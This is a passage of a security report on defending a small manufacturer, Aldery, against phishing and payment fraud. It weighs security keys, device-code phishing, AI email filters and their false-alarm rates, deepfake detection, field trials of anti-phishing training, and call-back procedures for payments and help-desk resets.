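C is the browser's record of the challenge and the address, and H is a function that condenses C into a short fingerprint. A is data from the device, including a fingerprint of the address where Joan registered. The plus sign means placing one after the other. The public key can check a signature but can't create one, so a thief who steals the service's database can't sign in as Joan.

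Suppose Joan opens a copy of the sign-in page at an address that differs by one letter. The copy can fetch a real challenge from the real service and pass it to her browser, but the browser is connected to the false address, and Joan's device has no key for it. Even if the device signed for the false address, the real service would reject the signature, and editing the address in the signed data would invalidate it. This protection works even if Joan doesn't notice the deception. She also can't read the private key to a caller, because the device never displays it.

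A password has no such link to a site. Neither does the six-digit code from an authenticator app, which the app calculates from a stored secret and the current time:

code = f(secret, time)

This formula doesn't use the site's address, so a code that Joan types into a false page also works on the real one until it expires. Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, analysed a page that exploited this. The page sent the victim's password to the attacker immediately and then requested the code, which would have given the attacker time to enter both on the real page. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes an April 2026 campaign that intercepted sign-in traffic in real time, a method that defeats any second step that isn't phishing-resistant.

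### Evidence from real attacks

The page Cloudflare analysed was part of an attack on its own staff. Within one minute on 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the company's sign-in page. The attacker had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to have noticed it. Three employees entered their passwords, but the attacker's attempts to use them failed because every Cloudflare employee had a security key. A very similar attack at around the same time breached the communications company Twilio.

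This is good evidence because the attacker had working passwords and only the keys blocked access. But it is a single incident, and Cloudflare sells several of the other products it credits with helping.

The largest study, Google's *New research* (2019), reports on a year-long project with New York University and the University of California, San Diego. The project covered 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million users, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*. When a sign-in looked suspicious, Google required extra proof that the user was genuine, and the researchers measured how often each kind of proof stopped the attack.

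| Extra proof | Automated attacks stopped | Mass phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Asking users questions about themselves, such as where they last signed in, stopped as little as 10% of phishing, because attackers can put the same questions on a fake page. No user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the study.

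Even a defence that stops 90% of attempts is weak protection against a patient attacker. The groups behind the targeted attacks charged about $750 to break into one account and kept trying for a month or more. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 41% of the time.

The result for security keys is limited because Google did not assign keys at random, and people who choose to carry one are probably more careful than average. Google also did not state how many key users were attacked. If none of n attacked users falls for phishing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 1% for 300 users but 10% for 30. Still, the design of the keys explains the result, which makes it more convincing than the count alone. The figures for codes and prompts are probably too favourable now that criminals can rent ready-made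 services that intercept both.

### Stolen sessions and weaker ways to sign in

After Joan signs in, the email service gives her browser a session token, a string of characters that identifies her on every later page. Anyone who copies the token can act as Joan until it expires. Her security key prevents an interception page from obtaining a token, because signing in through that page fails, but an infostealer on her computer can still copy a token that already exists.

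Aldery can limit the use of stolen session tokens by binding each session to the device. The browser keeps another private key in the computer's security chip and must regularly prove that it still has that key, so a token copied to another computer soon stops working. Where a service doesn't offer this, Aldery can shorten sessions and require the security key again before sensitive actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details. Neither measure stops malicious software from acting on Joan's own computer while she is signed in. After a theft, the company must also end all open sessions, as Cloudflare did for the three employees, because changing the password may leave the old session running.

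Security keys also give little protection if the account accepts a weaker sign-in method. If Aldery keeps passwords and text-message codes as a backup, an attacker can use a false page to tell Joan that her key isn't working and request a code instead. Google's perfect result applied only to people who used security keys exclusively, which is still unusual at work. SC Media's *Phishing-resistant authentication is taking off* reports that 93% of workforce users in data from the sign-in company Okta still used passwords in January 2025.

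Organisations can fix this by switching off weaker login methods, first for finance staff, executives and administrators, and by giving everyone a spare security key as a backup. Some old programs don't support security keys. Cloudflare solved this by putting its programs behind a gateway that requires a key for access.

### Device-code phishing

Device-code phishing is the most serious current gap, because the victim signs in on the genuine site. Televisions, printers and meeting-room equipment often lack a proper keyboard, so Microsoft and other companies let people sign in to them from another device. The equipment shows a short code, the user enters it on a Microsoft web page, and Microsoft gives the equipment access to the user's account.

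In the attack, the attacker's software takes the place of the equipment. Joan receives a message about an expiring password or a shared document, with a code and a link to Microsoft's real page. When she enters the code and approves the sign-in, Microsoft gives the attacker's software access to her account. A security key would work normally and not block the sign-in, because the address is genuine. It proves that Joan is on Microsoft's site, but not which device she means to authorise. Taiwo and Dubree note in *The New Hotness in Phishing* (2026) that the sign-in also often satisfies a company's access rules, because it comes through a legitimate Microsoft page.

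Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes a leading subscription service for such attacks. Microsoft and its partners disrupted the service in September 2026. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reports that it had compromised accounts at more than 10,000 organisations since February.

The EvilTokens service used AI to help write lures, but its most important use of AI came after the break-in. TechSpot's *Microsoft takes down EvilTokens service* (2026) reports that a chatbot could analyse up to 5,000 stolen emails at a time to find people who could approve large payments, their managers, and the suppliers and customers they dealt with. It then suggested a pretext for redirecting money. Microsoft advises companies to assume that criminals can understand a stolen inbox within minutes.

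The attacker can also use the stolen access to register their own device with the company. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Huntress that one operation registered 468 devices to 326 accounts at 305 organisations in November 2026. Such a device keeps its access after a password reset, so defenders have to delete it before they end open sessions and change the password.

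Microsoft's security software did not detect the attacks reliably. It raised the relevant alert for 25 of the 47 victims that Huntress could check. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 67%.

Device-code phishing is growing quickly. Okta's *Device code phishing* reports that the security company Push Security saw a 15-fold increase in such attacks on Microsoft 365 users during 2026, and that some attackers switched to it from intercepting sign-ins. They may have switched because phishing-resistant sign-in was blocking interception, but there are other possible explanations. Device-code phishing also works on accounts with weak protection, and a police operation in March 2026 disrupted a major interception service. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* reports that the service's users became more interested in device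 codes afterwards.

Most companies can simply block device-code sign-in altogether. If Aldery's meeting-room equipment needs it, the exception should cover only that equipment's accounts. Aldery should also restrict who can register devices and require a second sign-in step for each registration. To prevent similar attacks in which an employee authorises a malicious application, administrators can limit which applications staff may connect to their accounts. One person can change all these settings for the whole company.

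### Account recovery

People lose security keys and replace phones, so every company needs a way to let them back into their accounts. In an experiment that Google reported with its 2019 study, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when they needed it to prove their identity. At a company, many of those users would call the help desk, and attackers call it too, pretending to be locked-out employees.

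Aldery can reduce such calls by giving everyone two keys. If each key independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable when Joan needs it, she would be locked out 10% of the time with one key and 1% of the time with two. At an assumed $30 each, 360 keys would cost $10,800, about a quarter of the invoice in the original fraud. With fewer calls, the help desk has time for a slower check on the rest, such as a visit in person or an out-of-band check, and can add a day's delay for accounts that handle money.

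Some passkeys offer a partial alternative because they synchronise through an account with Apple, Google or another provider, so an employee who loses a phone can recover the passkey on a new one. But the company then depends on how well that account resists a false recovery request. Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* reports that businesses mostly choose passkeys that stay on one device.

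The introduction of passkeys also gives attackers a pretext. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used messages about passkeys to take over accounts. The attackers then added their own sign-in methods to keep access, and stole the companies' cloud data slowly, according to *Microsoft 365 Passkey Phishing Leads to Cloud Breach* (Jungco, 2026). Companies can defend against this by requiring an existing security key before anyone can add a sign-in method, and by alerting the employee through another channel when one is added. A company about to introduce passkeys should expect fake invitations to register, and is safest if staff register on a company computer without following a link.

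### Malicious files and payments

A strong sign-in method does not help if the victim runs the attacker's program. The fake page in the Cloudflare attack was set up to download remote-access software after collecting the password and code. No employee got that far, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation. Many IT departments use the same remote-access software, so a scanner that looks only for known malicious programs may let it through.

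The best control is a list of approved programs, with everything else blocked. This stops an unfamiliar file even if nobody has identified it as malicious, which matters when attackers can use AI to produce new variants of malware easily. The list takes work to maintain, because employees need new software and programs change with each update. Aldery could start with the finance office, where people use few programs, and leave the engineers until later. A useful first step everywhere would be to block remote-access tools that the company doesn't use.

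Attackers can obtain a fraudulent payment without getting anyone to sign in or open a file. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an automated business email compromise campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That is an average of 1.6 people per organisation, which suggests that the attackers selected recipients instead of writing to everyone. A typical target therefore had no colleague who had received the same email and could help them judge it.

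Payment software can hold any payment to newly changed bank details for a few days, limit the first payment to a new account, and require a second person's approval before releasing money. Many banks can also check whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient, though an accomplice may open an account in a similar name. A hold helps only if somebody uses the time to call the supplier on a known number.

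### Limiting the damage

Some attacks will get past all of these controls, so a company also has to limit what one compromised account or computer can do. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. Joan needs the supplier accounts but not the engineering drawings, and a salesman doesn't need permission to install software on other people's computers. Administrators should have a separate account for administration and read email from an ordinary one, so that a deceptive email never reaches an account that controls the whole company.

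Suppose 12 of Aldery's 180 accounts have administrator rights. An attacker who compromises one account at random has a 6.7% chance of getting one of them, and reducing the number to three lowers the chance to 1.7%. Restricting privileges also helps against real attackers, who don't choose at random, because it leaves fewer valuable accounts to find and lets the company concentrate its strictest controls on them. IntelFusions reports that the disrupted service, for example, sorted compromised users to find those in finance, executive or administrative roles.

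Device checks limit damage by allowing access only from computers that the company manages. An attacker who has Joan's password or session token would then also need her computer. However, the check relies on the company's list of devices, and the operation that Huntress tracked got past it by adding its own. Device checks therefore work only when combined with strict rules on registration.

Those devices also reported a version of Windows that Microsoft stopped supporting in 2021, and none had a hardware identifier. A check that requires up-to-date software and proof from the computer's security chip would have rejected them. An attacker can easily change the reported Windows version, but faking proof from the chip is much harder.

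A fast response also helps, but controls that work automatically are more important, especially at a company like Aldery, whose two-person help desk goes home in the evening. Cloudflare's employees began reporting the text messages within a minute. Its round-the-clock security team blocked the false site on company devices two minutes later and reset the stolen passwords 48 minutes after the attack began. Few companies could respond faster. Yet in some device-code attacks, the intruder registered a new device within ten minutes, so even a team like Cloudflare's might have been too late.

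### Checking who sent an email

Detection is meant to stop deceptive messages before anyone acts on them. The most reliable method is sender authentication, which checks whether an email comes from the domain in its address. The domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its email (a standard called SPF) and a public key for checking signatures on its messages (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the address that the recipient sees. It also lets the owner tell receiving servers to reject messages that fail.

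These standards make it hard to send an email from Norrby's exact address without access to Norrby's systems. They wouldn't have prevented the fraud at Aldery, because the attacker used an address with one different letter, and anyone who owns a lookalike domain can set up all three standards correctly. Messages that an attacker sends from a supplier's hijacked mailbox also pass the checks.

After the 2022 attack, Cloudflare decided to restrict access to sites on domains less than 24 hours old. This rule would have caught the page its employees visited, but an attacker can avoid it by registering a domain earlier. A mail system can also warn an employee when an address writes to them for the first time. This works against lookalike domains of any age, but it also flags every genuine new contact.

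### AI filters and the base-rate problem

Filters that use language models can judge a message's content as well as its origin. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails. It caught all 301 written by AI and all nine written by human experts, but missed ten of the 53 ordinary phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect. Its detection rate for that group was 81%, which is a better estimate than 97% for a company that receives similar phishing.

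The rate of false alarms matters even more, because nearly all the email that reaches a filter is legitimate. Let π be the share of emails that are phishing, s the share of phishing that the filter catches and f the share of legitimate emails that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged emails that really are phishing is then

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

Suppose that Aldery receives 10,000 emails a week, of which 20 are phishing, and that its filter catches 81% of them.

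| False-alarm rate (f) | Phishing emails caught | Legitimate emails flagged | Share of flagged emails that are phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 1% | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| 11% | 16 | 1,098 | 1.5% |

The last row uses the false-alarm rate that Heiding and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, which flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails. Staff who received more than a thousand mistaken warnings a week would soon ignore them all. Claude flagged none of the 18, but researchers would need about 3,000 legitimate emails without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Those emails should come from a real office, where genuine invoices, deadlines and requests to sign in look much like phishing.

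A company can make a filter more useful by applying it where fraud is more common. If 200 of Aldery's weekly emails discuss payments or bank details and two of those are fraudulent, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about four emails, nearly half of them fraudulent. Joan could check that many by phone. At the prices Heiding and colleagues estimate, screening all of Aldery's email would cost only $30 to $90 a week.

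Attackers can also adapt. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a phishing campaign that Microsoft blocked even though the attackers had probably used AI-written code to disguise it. AI-made attacks can therefore still leave signs that a filter recognises, but a case that a vendor chose to publish doesn't show how many others got through. Czybik and colleagues got almost all their test emails past a university's commercial filter. They call phishing detection "a notoriously hard problem" and recommend safeguards that limit the effect of human error.

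### Deepfake detection

Software that looks for synthetic voices or faces has a worse base-rate problem, because deepfake calls are much rarer than phishing emails. Suppose Aldery's help desk receives 1,000 calls a year and two use a cloned voice. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and flags 2% of genuine callers would produce about 20 false alarms and 1.8 correct alerts, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right.

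Those error rates are assumptions, and detectors could well do worse on real calls. They are trained on existing fakes, so they tend to do less well on voices made with newer software. Phone lines also remove some of the sound that a detector relies on, while noise reduction and poor connections can make a genuine voice seem artificial.

More fundamentally, a detector can only assess whether a voice is synthetic, but the help desk needs to know whether the caller is Joan. A human impostor would pass easily, and an attacker might use a "genuine" result to reassure a doubtful employee. Detection could still be useful to a bank that handles millions of recorded calls and can investigate suspicious ones. A company like Aldery can check the caller's identity directly by calling Joan back on her known number.

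### How fast organisations are adopting stronger sign-in

Most large organisations have started introducing phishing-resistant sign-in, but far fewer use it for everyone. The best usage data come from Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025), which analyses billions of sign-ins by its customers' staff. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, surveyed 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. HYPR, which sells passwordless sign-in, published *Three identity security trends shaping 2026*, and Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* reports on another survey.

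| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Use of any multifactor sign-in by employees | 70% |
| Okta | Use of phishing-resistant, passwordless sign-in by employees | 14.0%, up from 8.6% a year earlier |
| FIDO Alliance | Organisations whose main daily sign-in is still phishable | 57% |
| HYPR | Organisations that have introduced passwordless sign-in | 43%, mostly for less than half of their staff |
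| Biometric Update | Organisations that use passkeys at scale | 13% |

The results differ mainly because some surveys count a company as an adopter as soon as a few employees have passkeys. Just over two-thirds of the organisations in the FIDO Alliance's 2026 survey were adopters by the broadest measure, which includes pilot projects. A survey the Alliance commissioned in September 2024 found that 87% were introducing passkeys, but it covered only the United States and Britain, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't mean that adoption fell.

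As a rough projection from Okta's figures, use would pass half of employees about 2.6 years after the 14% measurement if it kept growing by 63% a year, or after nearly seven years if it kept rising by 5.4 percentage points a year. Okta's customers have already bought a modern sign-in service, so other companies are probably further behind. Some of the obstacles are matters of opinion. Among organisations in the 2026 FIDO survey that still used passwords, 24% were waiting for the technology to mature and 16% thought passwords with a second step were good enough.

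The suppliers and other third parties in Verizon's data resolved half of their problems with multifactor sign-in on cloud accounts within a month, but only 23% of them fixed every account. These figures can both be true because a single unfixed account is enough to keep a company out of the 23%. For example, if a supplier has ten weak accounts and an 86% chance of fixing each one, it has only a 22% chance of fixing them all.

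Even the 23% may not be safe from phishing, because Verizon measured multifactor sign-in in general, and much of that relies on codes or prompts that attackers can intercept. This affects Aldery however well it protects its own staff. If an attacker takes over a mailbox at Norrby, the next request to change bank details will come from Norrby's genuine address and pass sender authentication.

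## What training and checking procedures can do

When a fraudulent request comes from a supplier's real mailbox, sign-in methods and sender checks won't stop it, so an employee has to. A company can train staff to recognise deception, or give them procedures that protect the company even when they don't recognise it. Researchers have tested training on tens of thousands of people at work, with disappointing results. They have tested procedures much less, but procedures require less of employees.

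### Whether training reduces clicks

Many companies use what researchers call embedded training: they send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this method at a large company whose business includes transport and finance. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which part of it works. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial at a Californian hospital system. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied training that staff at an American financial technology company completed before any test email arrived.

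| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues (2021) | 14,773 employees over 15 months | A training page after each mistake, or none | 3,593 clicks with the page, 3,087 without |
| Lain and colleagues (2024) | 4,554 employees over six weeks | A training page, or a warning about consequences | Training no better than the warning |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 employees over eight months | Four kinds of training page, or an error page | Click rate 1.7 percentage points lower with training |
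| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 employees, one email each | A lecture, a lecture with exercises, or no training | 10.5% clicked with training, 9.8% without |

In the 2021 study, employees who could see the training page also took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password. This may be because the page reassured them. In a survey afterwards, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails.

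The hospital trial found a small benefit from training and the financial company's trial found none, but the two results are compatible. Only 462 participants in the financial company's trial, by Rozema and Davis, had no training, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect of training is wide. It runs from a click rate about two percentage points lower to one three and a half points higher, which includes the 1.7-point reduction at the hospital.

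Click rates depended far more on the email than on the training. At the hospital, they ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. An improvement like the hospital's would reduce the 19 clicks estimated earlier for Aldery's 180 employees to about 17. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course and how likely they were to click.

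Training may help more against convincing emails. In Rozema and Davis's trial, training's effect on clicks was nine to ten points more favourable for hard emails than for easy ones. But only about 170 untrained employees can have received a hard email, and Rozema and Davis treat the result as inconclusive.

### Why the effect is so small

Most people don't read the training. At the hospital, over half of visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Embedded training also doesn't reach anyone who hasn't clicked yet. About 10% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

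Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who received one and didn't complete it. The difference may reflect the kind of person who finishes training, although people who completed a plain web page showed no similar benefit. Forcing everyone to finish may not help, since Lain and colleagues found in 2024 that compulsory training did not significantly improve the results of the most susceptible staff. They concluded that embedded training works mainly by reminding people that phishing exists, which a short email could do more cheaply.

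*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Someone who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for someone who hadn't. Part of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click, whether because of habit, workload or job. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences can embolden people.

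The wording of the page seemed to matter. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or explained how such emails exploit emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the extra risk. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. However, each campaign had its own email and its own page, so their effects are hard to separate.

### More reports and faster reports

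Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on technical defences. Supporters of training can reply that clicks are the wrong measure. Once one employee reports a phishing email, the security team can delete it from every inbox, so a small rise in reporting could protect everyone.

Evidence that training increases reporting is weak. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 9.7% of trained employees and 8.9% of untrained ones reported the phishing email, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), a poster about the project, had given the increase in reporting from interactive training as 37%, but in the full paper it is about 11% and not statistically significant. Rewards for reporting made no observable difference in Lain and colleagues' 2024 study.

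Telling people that they were right to report an email may work better. In the 2021 study, employees who received confirmation that they had caught a malicious email went on to report more. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of this feedback, because only people who had already reported a malicious or simulated phishing email could receive it.

There is also no good evidence that training makes employees report faster. Rozema and Davis found a median reporting time of 21 minutes. Of the 17 emails that drew both reports and clicks, nine were reported before the first click. The report came first less often among employees who had done the interactive exercises than among untrained ones, but there were too few emails to draw a conclusion.

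The claim that a few reports can protect everyone is much better supported, and it doesn't depend on training. In Lain and colleagues' 2021 study, the company added a reporting button to its email program. About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour, and employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. In the last five months, their reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns. Only 68% of reports were accurate, but software sorted most of them. With about 21,000 users, IT staff had only about 1.5 reported emails a day to check. For an organisation of Aldery's size, the same rate would mean about five a year.

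How well this works depends on how many people receive the email. The chance of at least one report follows the same formula as the chance of at least one click, again assuming people act independently. The table uses the 9.6% overall reporting rate from Rozema and Davis and the assumption that a tenth of reports arrive within five minutes, as in the 2021 study.

| Recipients at Aldery | At least one report | At least one report within five minutes |
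|---|---|---|
| All 180 staff | Nearly 100% | 82% |
| The three people who can change bank details | 26% | 3% |
| Joan alone | 10% | 1% |

Reporting therefore works well against mass phishing but poorly against a message to the finance office. The table probably overstates the chance that a tailored message will be reported, since Francia and colleagues found that people were less inclined to report emails with more personal detail. Reports also come disproportionately from a few people, so an attacker who writes to three people may miss all the regular reporters. At the university Hydari and colleagues studied, 43% of those who reported one email reported the next, compared with 4% of everyone else.

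Someone also has to act on the report. Aldery's help desk staff go home in the evening, so a report sent at 7 pm would protect nobody until morning unless software could remove the email automatically.

A warning at the top of emails that look suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block, helped more than training did. In the 2021 study, employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while those who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times and those who saw a detailed one 1,289 times. But the company put these warnings only on its simulated phishing emails. A real filter would also put them on some genuine messages, and staff might learn to ignore them.

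### Spelling mistakes and other clues

Traditional training teaches people to look for spelling errors and odd phrasing. Suppose that 20% of phishing emails contain an obvious mistake, compared with 2% of genuine ones. Finding a mistake then multiplies the odds that an email is phishing by ten, while finding none lowers the odds by less than a fifth. If attackers use AI to correct their writing until only 2% of phishing emails contain an obvious mistake, finding one no longer changes the odds.

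Writing mistakes in an email are still worth noticing while some attackers make them. But good writing is no longer a sign of honesty, and people may still treat it as one. A company that tells staff to look for mistakes should at least add that a flawless email may be fraudulent.

Research on these clues gives little reason to build training around them. In *Phish Out of Water* (2026), Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues tested 26 clues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.2% clicked and 16.8% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 people showed no difference in clicking between the types. In Rozema and Davis's trial, people clicked on 7% of the easiest emails and 15% of the hardest. But the easiest emails combined visible errors with stories that didn't fit the company, so either could explain the lower click rate.

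The request in an email is a more durable clue than the writing style, because a fraudster can use a model to fix the grammar but still has to ask for the money. When Francia and colleagues asked people what had made simulated emails more or less convincing, their comments on writing style were split almost evenly between the two. People gave the requested action as a reason for suspicion in 76% of the comments about it, and the channel in 58 of the 62 comments about it. Training could therefore concentrate on a few requests, such as new bank details, a sign-in code or an account reset, and teach staff to check them however ordinary the message looks.

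### Whether personalised training works better

Czybik and colleagues recommend that training cover personalised phishing, and Francia and colleagues suggest examples that match employees' jobs, but neither group tested its recommendation. Matching examples to jobs is reasonable, because an accounts clerk needs to know about invoice fraud and a recruiter about malicious job applications. Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025), in *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, surveyed 93 HR and accounting employees at nine organisations and found that they often considered their training too generic. Only one of the 29 earlier studies the researchers reviewed had looked at how to design targeted campaigns. The survey did not test whether targeted training would protect employees.

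Schöni (2025) matched training material to each person's skill and found larger gains in their ability to detect phishing. In a small pilot at a university, *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) reports average quiz scores of 93 for customised training, 85 for a commercial course and 82 for no training. People taking a quiz know that some of the emails are fake, a warning that busy employees don't get at work.

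The hospital trial is closer to real conditions. Two of its four training pages explained the exact email the employee had just clicked on, and neither did consistently better than the generic pages. None of these studies trained employees on personalised AI-written examples and then sent personalised phishing to their real inboxes. A trial could randomly assign employees to either that training or ordinary training, send both groups personalised phishing, and count reports as well as clicks.

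### Procedures for payments and account resets

Official advice has moved towards checks that work even when nobody spots the fake. In May 2025, when criminals were using AI-generated voice messages to impersonate senior American officials, the FBI told people to look up the supposed caller's number independently and ring it. The same month, after the attacks on British retailers, the NCSC told organisations to review how their help desks identify callers before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with extra privileges.

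Suppose Joan Petrie takes a call at ten past four on a Friday from an attacker using the voice of Aldery's managing director, Colin Reeve, cloned from a recorded trade-fair talk. The caller tells her that Norrby Castings has changed banks and won't ship Monday's order until Aldery pays the $40,000 invoice. An email with the new account details arrives during the call.

If Aldery has no rules for this, Joan relies on what she knows. The voice is familiar, the invoice is due, and she has permission to change the details and pay, so she sends the money before five.

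Now suppose Aldery has three rules. Someone must confirm any change of bank details by ringing the supplier on the number already on file. A second person must approve the change. The payment software then holds the first payment to the new account for two working days. Joan tells the caller that she has to ring Norrby, and he offers her a direct line to its accounts manager. She may believe throughout that he is Reeve, but she rings the number on file instead, finds the office closed and leaves the change until Monday, when Norrby says it hasn't changed banks.

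The attacker then calls the help desk using a clone of Joan's voice. The caller knows Joan's date of birth, postcode and manager's name, and says she has a new phone and can't sign in. A technician without a fixed procedure might well reset the account, especially if he has spoken to Joan before and recognises the voice.

Under a stricter rule, the technician uses those details only to find Joan's account. He then ends the call and rings the mobile number Aldery has held for months, and the real Joan tells him she didn't ask for a reset. If the caller says her phone has been stolen, the technician rings Joan's manager on a known number, and the manager has to see Joan in person before confirming the request. Because Joan handles payments, Aldery also delays the reset by a day and alerts her through her other contact details.

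Each check still has a weak point. An attacker who persuades a phone company to transfer Joan's number will receive the technician's call. So will an attacker who has already changed her number in the staff records, which is why the technician shouldn't rely on a recently changed number. A call to Norrby fails if the person who answers is part of the fraud or has been fooled by it.

A second approver adds less protection than expected if both people look at the same evidence. Suppose each would miss a fraudulent change 30% of the time. If they check independently, both will miss it 9% of the time, but if the second person trusts the first in half the cases, this rises to nearly 20%. The second approver should therefore ask who rang the supplier, on which number and who answered, instead of rereading the forged email.

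### What the checks cost and how they fail

Checking changes of bank details costs little because suppliers rarely change banks. If Aldery has 120 suppliers and a tenth of them change banks each year, twelve calls of 15 minutes take three hours. At $30 an hour, the calls cost $90, which is worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of losing a $40,000 invoice by about a quarter of a percentage point. An hour of annual training for all 180 employees would cost $5,400 in wages and would have to cut that chance by 13.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Training also covers other threats, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the small effects in the field trials seem unlikely to make up the difference.

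Help-desk checks take more time. If each employee needs one reset a year and the check adds ten minutes, Aldery's technicians spend an extra 30 hours a year. Employees also lose working time while they wait, and the wait is worst for someone who is travelling and has lost both phone and laptop. Holding a payment for two days hardly matters for an invoice due in a month, but it could stop production if a machine breaks and the only supplier of the part requires payment the same day.

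Companies therefore allow exceptions, usually for urgent requests and senior people, and attackers can claim both urgency and seniority. If Reeve can waive the call to a supplier, perhaps one genuine change in a hundred will involve a waiver, but a fraudster who knows about it will use it every time. An emergency procedure should be faster but just as secure. For example, two directors could each ring the supplier on the known number and then release the payment the same day.

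Staff under pressure may break a rule even when nobody has formally waived it. Joan may know that she should ring Norrby and still hesitate to keep the managing director waiting, particularly if he sounds angry. Reeve can help by telling all staff in advance that he will never ask them to skip the check, and that nobody will get into trouble for a late payment. Software that won't release the money without a second approval helps more, because Joan then can't make the payment alone, even if she wants to.

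A lawsuit over a 2023 cyberattack on Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, shows how a check can fail. Clorox sued its IT contractor Cognizant in July 2025, alleging that Cognizant's help desk had given an intruder passwords without verifying the caller's identity. Clorox says it had supplied a procedure for verifying callers, and puts its losses at $380 million. Cognizant says Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service and was responsible for its own security. If the allegations are true, the intruder needed neither AI nor a good pretext, because the technician skipped the identity check.

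In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received a call about a confidential deal from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive noticed something odd about the voice and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This improvised question was a good check because the answer was recent and unlikely to be in any leaked database. But the executive asked it only after becoming suspicious, whereas a compulsory call to a known number doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion.

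These cases can't show how often such checks work, because companies rarely publicise failed frauds. Researchers could measure this by making the same fake reset requests to help desks with and without a call-back rule. A company can run a simpler test by having someone phone its help desk posing as a locked-out director about to miss a flight, and recording whether the technician calls back before resetting the account.
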